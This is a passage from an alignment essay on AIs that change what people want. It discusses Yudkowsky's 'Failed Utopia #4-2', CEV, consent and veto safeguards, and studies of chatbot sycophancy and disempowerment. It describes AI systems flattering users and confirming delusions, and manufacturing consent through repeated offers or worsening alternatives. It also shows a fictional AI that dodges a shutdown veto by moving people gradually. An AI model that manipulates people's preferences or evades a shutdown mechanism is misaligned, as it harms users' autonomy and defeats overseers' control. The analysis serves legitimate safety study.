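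The basic model also leaves out people's preferences about how their wishes change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish wanting to have certain preferences from caring about how one comes to have them. Bob might accept changing his mind after reading a good book but object to an AI that chooses his reading in order to change it. His reward functions can score the AI's actions, but they can't directly score the change from one outlook to another. Stephen's complaint is largely of this kind. He might accept falling out of love with Helen over many years, yet refuse to let an AI cause it by moving her to another planet.

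Carroll and his colleagues also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible outlooks and how its actions would change them. In practice, it would have to learn this from imperfect evidence. They think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the objectives go wrong even when the AI has this knowledge. The assumption also makes the model a good fit for the AI in the story, which could predict every argument Stephen would make.

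### From satisfying preferences to limiting influence

If preferences are this unstable, perhaps AIs should aim at something else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI should meet standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A good doctor, for example, doesn't raise her approval ratings by making patients easier to please, even if that would work. The difficulty then becomes writing the standards. They would clearly forbid what happens to Bob, but people might disagree about how hard a good trainer should push Diana.

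More recent work has started to set out what limits on influence might look like. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic reward model but criticise ParetoUD because it would so often recommend doing nothing. They think that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence and not try to eliminate it. In their proposal, an AI tries to improve its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within five constraints:

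- *Inner coherence.* It must not create too much conflict between the person's passing wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement.* By the preferences they have at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence.* It must not move the person's preferences too far, or too fast, from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
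- *Epistemic integrity.* It must not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran treat beliefs and preferences separately, which addresses one of the gaps in the earlier model. If the conspiracy theories are false, the AI would violate epistemic integrity by using them to win Bob over, whatever he would say afterwards.

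Stephen's case is a harder test. Reflective endorsement relies on his later judgment, so the AI passes if he is content by the time anyone asks. It has told him the truth, so it probably satisfies epistemic integrity as well. Empowerment requires the most caution when an AI is unsure what people want, but this AI knows exactly what Stephen wants. Inner coherence might count against the AI at first, while he is torn between his new partner and his promises to Helen, but that conflict would fade if he stopped caring about the promises.

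The remaining constraint, bounded influence, seems the most likely to protect him. He would have gone on loving Helen if the AI had left him on Earth, so the move shifts his preferences far from that baseline. The constraint adds up the size of the shift at every step and compares the total with a fixed limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a complete change in preferences lasting 10 steps would total 10, while a shift of 0.05 lasting 1,000 steps would total 50. Counting every step is a sensible way to discourage lock-in, but it also penalises a teacher whose pupil keeps a modest love of music for life, unless the baseline already includes such a teacher.

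Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and haven't tested it experimentally. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use, and how large the limits should be. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. An AI that is certain it can make people happier might treat Stephen's attachment to Helen as another such case, so whoever sets the baseline has to decide which attachments the AI may treat that way.

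## What today's AI systems show

No AI in use today could move Stephen to Mars, and none has produced a mildly unfriendly outcome for a whole society. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, often about their partners, jobs and health, and many rate the answers. Researchers can therefore study, on a small scale, whether people approve of influence that their own values would reject.

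A small version of Stephen's case would need someone to be informed about an outcome and refuse it beforehand, then judge it favourably later. Studies so far have mostly measured parts of this, such as how people feel after a conversation or whether they would use the chatbot again.

### From clicks to conversations

This worry predates chatbots, since many recommender systems learn from clicks and people can keep clicking on things they disapprove of. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that half of Americans consider themselves addicted to their phones. This suggests that clicks are a poor guide to what people want on reflection, though it doesn't show that any recommender system changed what they want.

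Chatbot developers used people's comparisons of answers to train a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then trained the chatbot to give answers that the model scored highly. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and other researchers studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots trained this way to favor answers users like over true ones.

Developers now also train chatbots on examples generated from written principles, although human feedback is still central. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but hasn't disappeared. Kirk and her colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior toward users increased by about one point a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Both trends could be real, since a chatbot can flatter people less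 while acting more like a friend.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues studied how often a chatbot might lead people away from the truth or their own values. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025.

Sharma and his colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when they don't really hold that view. Or it might write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles that a person discovers for themselves, so a chatbot that replaced someone's values with better ones would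 still disempower them.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could misuse that position, but most patients benefit from going.

A smaller Claude model first removed conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

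| Kind of distortion | What makes a case moderate | What makes a case severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgment systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

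Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and together they occurred in at most about 1 in 700. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

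In some of the severe cases, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users had mostly asked for this, wanting to know whether they were wrong or what to say next, and they seldom argued with the answer.

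Sharma and his colleagues found that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater could call every moderate case severe and still meet it. So the rates are best read as rough estimates.

### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and his colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held across different topics, so the difference isn't just due to people rating conversations about love more generously than conversations about code.

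These ratings are still weak evidence that people preferred the distorting answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the raters never saw a more careful answer to the same question. People who leave ratings may also be unusually pleased or annoyed.

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, and most showed no regret, although some had lost money or damaged their relationships. Ratings were well below average when people seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. Some had sent Claude's drafts to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

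The study compared ratings of different conversations rather than two ratings from the same person, so it doesn't quite show the reversal that Anthropic's summary describes, in which people like such conversations at the time but rate them poorly after acting on them. The researchers also treated expressions of regret as one sign that somebody had acted against their values. A user who sent a scripted message and was delighted with the result would have been much harder to spot, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the researchers found these cases.

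Neither group is a clear example of a mildly unfriendly outcome. The people who regretted their messages had made ordinary mistakes with a chatbot's help, and they later disapproved of the result. The people who adopted false beliefs are more like Bob, the imaginary man whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist. They approved, but their approval depended on a false belief, and some of them were plainly worse off.

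Sharma and his colleagues suggest that the high ratings may also come from a lasting wish to defer. Someone who finds decisions exhausting might be glad to leave them to a chatbot, even after thinking it over. The researchers don't count deference as disempowering in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to hand over authority. A person who really values being told what to do would have accepted the chatbot's influence beforehand, so their judgments before and after don't conflict. A thumbs up could reflect either this lasting wish or a moment's relief. The regretted messages suggest that at least some users didn't want to defer as much as they did, but nobody knows how typical these users are.

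Potential harm was also much more common than signs of actual harm. Going by the published rates, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion contained signs that the user had adopted false beliefs. For action distortion, about one in fifty contained signs that the user had acted against their values. The true figures could be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to tell it, and people who don't realize they were misled can't report it. They could also be lower, because the ratings are imperfect and a transcript shows only part of a person's life.

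### Does training reward it?

If users like these conversations, training a chatbot to please users might produce more such conversations, as the theory of real-time and final reward would predict. Sharma and his colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers wrote 3,600 imaginary conversations and kept the 360 most likely to elicit a disempowering answer from a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 answers to each. The researchers drew sets of these answers and kept the one in each set that the preference model scored highest, a method called best-of-*N* sampling. Larger sets make the chosen answer reflect the model's preferences more strongly, so if it favoured disempowering answers, they should be chosen more often as the sets grew.

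These answers became neither more common nor noticeably rarer. The preference model was roughly neutral towards them, whereas raw thumbs-up ratings would probably have favoured them. So this kind of training may not cause the problem, but it can't be relied on to remove it. The result is also less reliable because the grading was noisy. The model that graded the answers sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version ended with a phrase like "but you know best".

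Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase took months, and the researchers can't say what caused it. People may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems with a chatbot. Or, as the models got better at routine work, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple failures, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the rated ones.

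All of this evidence comes from one company's product. Outside researchers can't easily check it, because they normally have to rely on what companies publish or on public collections of conversations that don't represent ordinary use. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Experiments can assign similar people to different chatbots and compare the results, which Sharma's study couldn't do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on flattery. The final version, published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

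The researchers first checked how much existing chatbots flatter people. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post they chose. On average, the 11 AI models tested sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers told one version to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it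 again for similar questions.

These people seem to have preferred the version that served them worse, but we can't be sure it was worse. Some of them may have behaved well in their quarrel, in which case the disapproving chatbot would have misled them. The experiment also had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from the effect of being criticized. The other two experiments partly avoid the first problem, because participants imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had already judged their side to be wrong. In those experiments, the flattering answer made people even more convinced that they were right than it had in the first.

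*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were all even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among people who worked with an ordinary GPT model. Yet the people using GPT became slightly more confident between the first round and the third. A chatbot can evidently make people surer of themselves without bringing them closer to the truth, at least in a puzzle where they have no personal stake.

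Many of Cheng's participants described the flattering chatbot as fair, objective or honest. Those who wanted an honest outside opinion might well have refused it if they had known that the researchers had told it to agree with them. The researchers revealed this at the end, after participants had given their ratings. Asking for the ratings again at that point would have shown how much participants still approved of the chatbot.

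In a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues, few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons, according to *Tailored to you* (2026). People may find flattery harder to resist than a bad argument because they already suspect the flattery is true.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

A single conversation can't show what happens when people have time to adapt. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was flattering, neutral or challenging, and the rest used no chatbot. The neutral chatbot offered several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing, a comparison missing from Cheng's design.

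People felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to the other two. But at the end they were less satisfied with their dealings with real people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers attribute this to people feeling almost as well understood by the flattering chatbot as by the people in their lives, which made those people seem less special. The effect is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

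In a related experiment with 1,099 people, a flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's view less, than a neutral one did. This is a reason to be careful with Cheng's results. Cheng's participants reported on their own behaviour, not the other person's, so both findings can be true. But some of Cheng's effect may have come from the disapproving chatbot.

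Ibrahim and her colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. This is better evidence of preference than Cheng's ratings because each person had compared the alternatives. But participants chose after short conversations, without knowing what three weeks of flattery might do to their satisfaction with their friends.

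Another group of 228 people said they valued emotional support and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI. The flattering chatbot was especially good at providing both. But these were different participants, and someone who would rather be comforted by a friend may still accept comfort from a chatbot. The results therefore don't show that people end up enjoying something they would have turned down.

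### A month with a companion

Kirk and her colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot acts like a friend. They had 2,028 British adults talk briefly with an AI every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked with one only once and answered questions a month later.

The researchers used a steering vector to control how friendly the AI was. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a certain behavior. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship.

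After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the cold ones. If both trends continued in a straight line, which nobody has tested, the difference would disappear after about eleven more conversations. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the cold ones.

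Attachment didn't fade in the same way. As the weeks went by, people felt sadder about their conversations ending, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access to the AI, and some sadness then is natural. But they also felt less understood by it than they had at the start. Kirk and her colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence.

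Stephen's AI predicts that he will resist at first and then enjoy his new life more and more. In this trial, people instead enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions most at the beginning. After four weeks with an AI, they had become more attached to it, but their psychological and social health showed no detectable improvement. This looks more like a mild habit than a mildly unfriendly outcome, which would have left them happier.

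The results also complicate the theory that longer plans favour more influence. A company that trained its chatbot on first impressions would overestimate how much people like a relationship-seeking AI. Ratings collected over a month would correct some of that error, but would still slightly favour the relationship-seeking versions. If the company instead measured how much people wanted to come back, a longer trial could make those versions look better than they are.

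*Tailored to you* reports that people in a 2025 trial by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Sharma and his colleagues note that the trial found no lasting improvement in wellbeing. So people may let an AI influence important decisions even when they gain little from it.

### Asking the same people before and after

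Kirk's participants answered the same questions repeatedly, so we can see how their feelings changed. But nobody seems to have told people beforehand what a chatbot would probably do to them, recorded who refused, and then asked the same people again after they had used it. Without answers from before and after, we can't tell whether someone has come to approve of something they would have rejected or got what they wanted all along.

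One obstacle to studying such outcomes with today's AI systems is that researchers need consent. Suppose 1,000 people read an accurate description of a companion chatbot and its likely effects, and 600 refuse to use it. The researchers can give it only to the 400 who accepted, so they can't learn whether it would have made the other 600 happier. If they left the worst effects out of the description to get more volunteers, people's answers would no longer be informed.

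Companies don't face the same obstacle, since they often change a chatbot for all its users at once. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT so flattering that people complained publicly. Researchers could describe a planned update of this kind to users, record who would refuse it, and question those users again months after its release. If many of them then thought the update had made their lives better, and still thought so after learning exactly how it had influenced them, that would be a small but real case of the conflict between Stephen's two judgments.

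## Whether informed wishes, consent, vetoes or a way back would prevent it

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" tells Stephen that it knows exactly how people would have wanted it built, but that nobody programmed it to care. Designers could instead build an AI that acts on what people would want if they understood the consequences. They could also make it ask people first, stop when enough of them object, or leave them a way home. Any of these safeguards might have helped Stephen, but a capable AI could satisfy any one of them and still leave him on Mars.

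### Acting on informed wishes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described an AI that would follow people's informed wishes. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his "decision" and the choice he would make if he knew better, box B, his "volition". Extrapolating a volition means using a model of someone's mind to work out what that person would choose after certain improvements.

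Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, would do this for everyone alive:

1. *Model people's minds.* The AI models each person in enough detail to predict how they would change their mind.
2. *Add knowledge.* It works out what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
3. *Add thought.* It works out what they would conclude with more time or a quicker mind.
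4. *Apply their wishes about themselves.* Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would ask what a less hateful Fred wants, and would leave out the murder.
5. *Let them grow up together.* It predicts how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their views in a padded cell.
6. *Look for agreement.* It acts where people's extrapolated wishes coincide, and keeps options open where they scatter.
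7. *Ask what should come next.* People might want a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all, and CEV would then replace itself or shut down.

In the sixth step, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people to rule a future out than to bring one about. He soon had doubts about fixing such rules at the start, because they might make a bad first design too hard to replace.

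An AI that followed these steps would probably have left Stephen at home, because he refuses the new life even after hearing what it offers, and nearly everyone else objects too. The programmer wouldn't have needed to think of marriage in advance. Yudkowsky compares human motives to a sum with hundreds of terms. In his example, a programmer copies only the first ten into an AI, which ignores the rest however accurately those ten were copied. The 107 precautions were a longer list with the same weakness. An AI using CEV would look for the missing terms in people themselves.

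This is much harder to build than a list. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only for people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target. Even if they could, they would still have to decide what counts as informed.

### Informed by what?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. Suppose people who spend time in bliss-producing machines usually come to see bliss as the highest good. You care about other things now, but you would agree with them if you tried a machine. A better-informed version of you that has tried one will tell you to plug in, while a version that hasn't will tell you to stay out, and each can accuse the other of missing something.

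What CEV does with Stephen also depends on what counts as being informed. He refuses if it means reading an accurate description of Mars, but if it means living through a simulated year there, he may fall in love with his new partner and accept. An AI could then move him to Mars in the name of his informed wishes, although the man in the cell would have begged it not to.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a universe of tiny mirrors and flowing light, which he can't explain to the original Joe but compares to abstract jazz. The original Joe would rather have happy puppies. Galaxy Joe has either discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and Carlsmith doubts that any neutral fact could show which. People have to choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves.

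Yudkowsky partly anticipated this with his concept of distance. A wish is short-distance if you would readily accept it once somebody explained it, and long-distance if it would be incomprehensible to you. If people's remote future selves would love cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, he thinks an AI shouldn't fill their lives with cheesecake, though it might stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

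Extrapolating people's wishes only a short distance would protect Stephen fairly well. But Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to go far enough to reveal ordinary practices that people will one day see as crimes, as they now see slavery. Some of those discoveries might take far more explanation than people today would sit through.

### Would everyone's wishes agree?

CEV also needs different people's wishes to overlap, and Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* whether they would. Yudkowsky has argued that a future missing a single ingredient, such as contact with reality, could be almost worthless. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of experience machines. If they still felt that way after reflection, their ideal future would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards.

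They might come to agree with him if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this kind of hope a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Carlsmith doesn't claim that small differences must be disastrous, since he thinks plenty of people would produce a decent future if they were in charge.

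Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons not to rely on the large amount of agreement that already exists between people. People with very different aims can all want health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Some agreement also comes from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the American government pressed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

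People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that seem close now could end up far apart after more of it. The essay compares people to two walkers who set off from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart. They are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Forethought therefore puts more hope in partial agreement combined with trade and compromise than in everyone reaching the same view.

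A more hopeful essay, *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, predicts that reflection would produce a lot of agreement about whether enslaving people is wrong, and less about matters like ice cream. Stephen's complaint raises both kinds of question. People might disagree about whether a perfect new partner is better than a familiar old one, since that may be closer to taste, but whether an AI may break up marriages by force is much like the question about slavery. If people agreed about force and differed about partners, CEV would leave couples alone.

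But suppose 80% of people would decide on reflection that everyone should have a better partner, and would want it strongly enough to impose it on the other 20%, including Stephen. CEV could then give him the same life on Mars, this time with the majority's approval. Yudkowsky admits that a selfish 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest, but he doesn't build in a list of rights to prevent it because he expects he would get some of them wrong.

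An AI could instead follow each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because the programmers would have to write permanent rules for how individuals affect one another. A collective process could later switch to individual volitions, but individual volitions could not combine to correct the rules.

### One person with a veto

Since the extrapolation might go wrong, Yudkowsky considers having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to check it. The judge would look at the predicted future before the AI brought it about, and could approve or veto it but not ask for changes.

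But a judge might reject a good future out of shock. Yudkowsky thinks that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. The objection from moral progress applies here too, and with a judge, one horrified person could stop the progress for everybody. But without a judge, people would have to trust an extrapolation that nobody has checked.

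Suppose 90 of every 100 extrapolated futures are good, and the judge rejects 30% of the good ones out of shock and passes 20% of the bad ones by mistake.

| | Good futures that go ahead | Bad futures that go ahead | Futures the judge blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| One judge, one attempt | 63 | 2 | 35 |
| One judge, up to three attempts | about 93 | about 3 | about 4 |

With one attempt, the judge gives up 27 good futures to stop 8 bad ones. This is worth it only if a bad future is at least 3.4 times as far below the present world as a good one is above it. The judge seems much more useful if the programmers can revise the design and try again. But the last row's figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and a judge horrified by the first future would probably dislike the second for similar reasons.

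Repeated attempts also give the programmers more control. Choosing among three designs takes about 1.6 bits of information, and choosing among sixteen takes four. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, because people who look through sixteen futures for one they like are steering the outcome.

A last judge might well have saved Stephen, whose objection would be easy to understand, but that would depend on what the judge saw. A year after the move, Mars might look like a pleasant place full of couples in love, and a judge who saw only that could approve it. The judge would also need to know who these people used to live with and whether anyone had asked them before the move. Some readers of the story would have approved even knowing this.

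Other cases would be hard for any judge. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that follows babies' wishes, finds that they don't particularly want to become ordinary human beings, and turns them into something else. The judge sees weeping parents but also reads wise philosophers' explanations of why this is right. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

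### An AI that has to ask

A judge decides on behalf of everybody else, so it may seem safer to make the AI get each person's agreement. "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about an AI with this restriction. According to the wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro orders an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Hanna, an AI expert who heads the games studio, builds an AI to play Princess Celestia, the ruler of the ponies. The AI's only goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and it has to do this with their consent.

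The AI offers to upload people by transferring their minds to a computer, so that they can live in the game. According to TV Tropes, the AI learns so much about human psychology and gains so much influence over the outside world that it can arrange events to make almost anyone agree, however reluctant. Civilization slowly collapses around those who stay behind.

An AI that must get people's consent has an incentive to obtain it, and it can do so in several ways without lying. One is to keep asking. If the AI can ask again every day and acceptance is permanent, someone with a 1% chance of giving in each day has a 97% chance of giving in within a year.

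It can also let the alternative get worse. We supposed earlier that Stephen values Mars at 2 and his old life at 6 before the change. If life on Earth fell to 1, he would agree to go to Mars even though he still valued it at only 2. An AI that caused the fall would be using a threat, but one that merely declined to help might also get his consent.

Refusing an AI's offer can become a worse option even if the AI does nothing except make the offer honestly. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, one wants to leave, a second will leave only after one person has gone, a third only after two have, and so on. Everyone ends up leaving, and each person has consented. Yet 99 of them would have preferred that nobody go, and would have voted against letting the AI make the offer.

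Consent to the last step of a plan isn't consent to the whole plan. Someone might sincerely agree to be uploaded on the final day but, if asked years earlier, would have refused a plan in which an AI emptied the world around them until they agreed. By that earlier judgment, the outcome can still be mildly unfriendly.

If the AI in Yudkowsky's story had needed consent, Stephen could have stayed on Earth that night. The AI's precautions already forbid lying and secretly arranging people's lives, so it couldn't have copied all of Celestia's methods. But it could have openly offered to end ageing only for those who moved to Mars. Stephen might refuse at thirty but accept at eighty, when he was in pain. If Helen accepted before he did, he would lose her even though nobody had moved him.

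Some of these gaps can be closed by making refusals as lasting as acceptances, forbidding the AI to withhold help it could easily give, and asking people about whole plans. But this is still a list of precautions, with the same weakness as the programmer's list of 107.

*MLP*, an essay on *My Little Pony* and its fans, reports that readers of "Friendship is Optimal" split about evenly between calling its world a utopia and a horrifying dystopia. It adds that a typical response was to think that world would be hell but still better than the present one. These reactions don't show how much the consent mattered to readers, because the story also offers an escape from death and misery.

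### The 90% rule

The programmer in "Failed Utopia #4-2" included one veto, a rule that shuts the AI down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. The veto probably prevents further harm, since the AI tells Stephen to be glad that the AI didn't last longer, but it does almost nothing about what has already happened to him.

The threshold is so high that, in a population of eight billion, 800 million people who don't ask for the AI's death can keep it running against the wishes of the other 7.2 billion. About one person in twelve is under five. If small children count as part of humanity but are too young to ask, roughly 98% of everyone else has to want the AI dead. The AI's figure of 89.8% would then mean that almost everybody who could object had done so.

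The result also depends on whose wishes count. The AI has created a partner for every adult, and these billions of new people might not want it to die. If they counted, the share wanting it dead could stay near 50% even if every original human objected. The AI in the story evidently leaves them out, but a programmer who forgot to exclude them could lose the veto.

The timing is a worse problem, because people can object only after the AI has moved them. The AI could also have avoided the veto by moving people gradually. Suppose it had moved a tenth of humanity each week, and each group had become content within a week, as it forecast. If people could withdraw their requests, only about a tenth of humanity would have been asking for the AI's death at any one time. Making requests permanent would solve this, but it would also count people who had sincerely changed their minds.

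Only the AI could have taken Stephen home that night, so shutting it down prolongs his separation. Such a rule may even encourage haste, because an AI that expects people to shut it down has a reason to finish its work first and make it hard to undo.

A better rule would hold the vote before the change. But if blocking a plan required 90% of people to refuse it, a plan that 85% refused would still go ahead. If 10% were enough, 800 million people could block an end to ageing for everybody. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' cautious objective, has a similar problem, because a single possible objector can leave the AI with no permitted action.

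A change needs no vote if each person can decline it. Ending ageing is one example, provided anyone who wants to grow old may do so. Separating men from women is different, because Stephen can't keep his marriage if the AI moves Helen. A low threshold for blocking a change like that seems reasonable, since people who want new partners could look for them without the AI separating every other couple.

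### A way home

People who can veto a change beforehand have to judge a life they haven't tried. They could judge it better if they could try it and come back. A change is reversible if somebody can restore what it altered without too great a sacrifice. A trial period ends on a fixed date, and an exit right lets each person leave whenever they like.

In a short story in the magazine Strange Horizons, an AI called Allocator offers a man a simulated tour of life in the future. It tells him that he will be in no danger and can return at any time. When it asks whether he consents, he says he supposes so.

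A short tour can show Stephen what Mars is like, but not what it would be like to have loved someone there for a year. A longer trial can show him that, but it also gives him time to adapt. Suppose that 90% of eight billion people want to go home on the first day, and that the number halves every week. Most people take much longer to get over losing a husband or wife, but this rate is broadly consistent with the AI's forecast.

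| When the first ship leaves | People who still want to go |
|---|---|
| First day | 7.2 billion |
| After 4 weeks | 450 million |
| After 13 weeks | about 880,000 |
| After 26 weeks | about 107 |

An AI could give everyone a permanent right to leave after six months and expect almost nobody to use it. After the decades of separation in the story, almost nobody would use such a right either.

Going home is also worth less to someone whose spouse doesn't return. Stephen, for example, wouldn't get back the life he shared with his wife. After four weeks, about 5.6% of people in the table want to return. If husbands and wives decided independently, both would want to return in only 0.3% of couples. Real couples wouldn't decide independently, but a man on Mars can't ask his wife on Venus what she plans to do.

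One improvement is to bring everybody home automatically when the trial ends, let them settle in again, and only then ask whether they want to go back to Mars. They would remember both lives, and the AI couldn't benefit from their reluctance to move. The AI could also ask them once on Mars and once at home. If Stephen gave the same answer in both places, that would be good evidence of what he wants. If he said yes on Mars and no at home, he would again face the conflict between two judgments, but he would be at home with Helen.

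Even this trial would do things that nobody could undo. The verthandi would exist, and they would be abandoned if the men were sent home. Some marriages wouldn't survive a year in which each partner had loved someone else. Stephen might refuse the trial for these reasons without being closed-minded. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes a similar case, in which a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this can reasonably choose not to read it.

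A way back therefore works best when people use it to decide whether to begin a change, and much less well as compensation for a change that an AI has forced on them. Yudkowsky similarly thinks an AI shouldn't be designed to start by taking steps that nobody can reverse.

### Kind owners and their pets

Suppose all of these safeguards work. The AI reads Stephen's wishes correctly, asks his permission, ends ageing, and leaves him with Helen. The philosopher Robert Sparrow would still object. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he argues that a superintelligence would take away our freedom even if it never did anything we disliked.

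Sparrow starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the dog is free only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow explains what is wrong with this using the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to consider the interests of those it affects, as they see those interests themselves.

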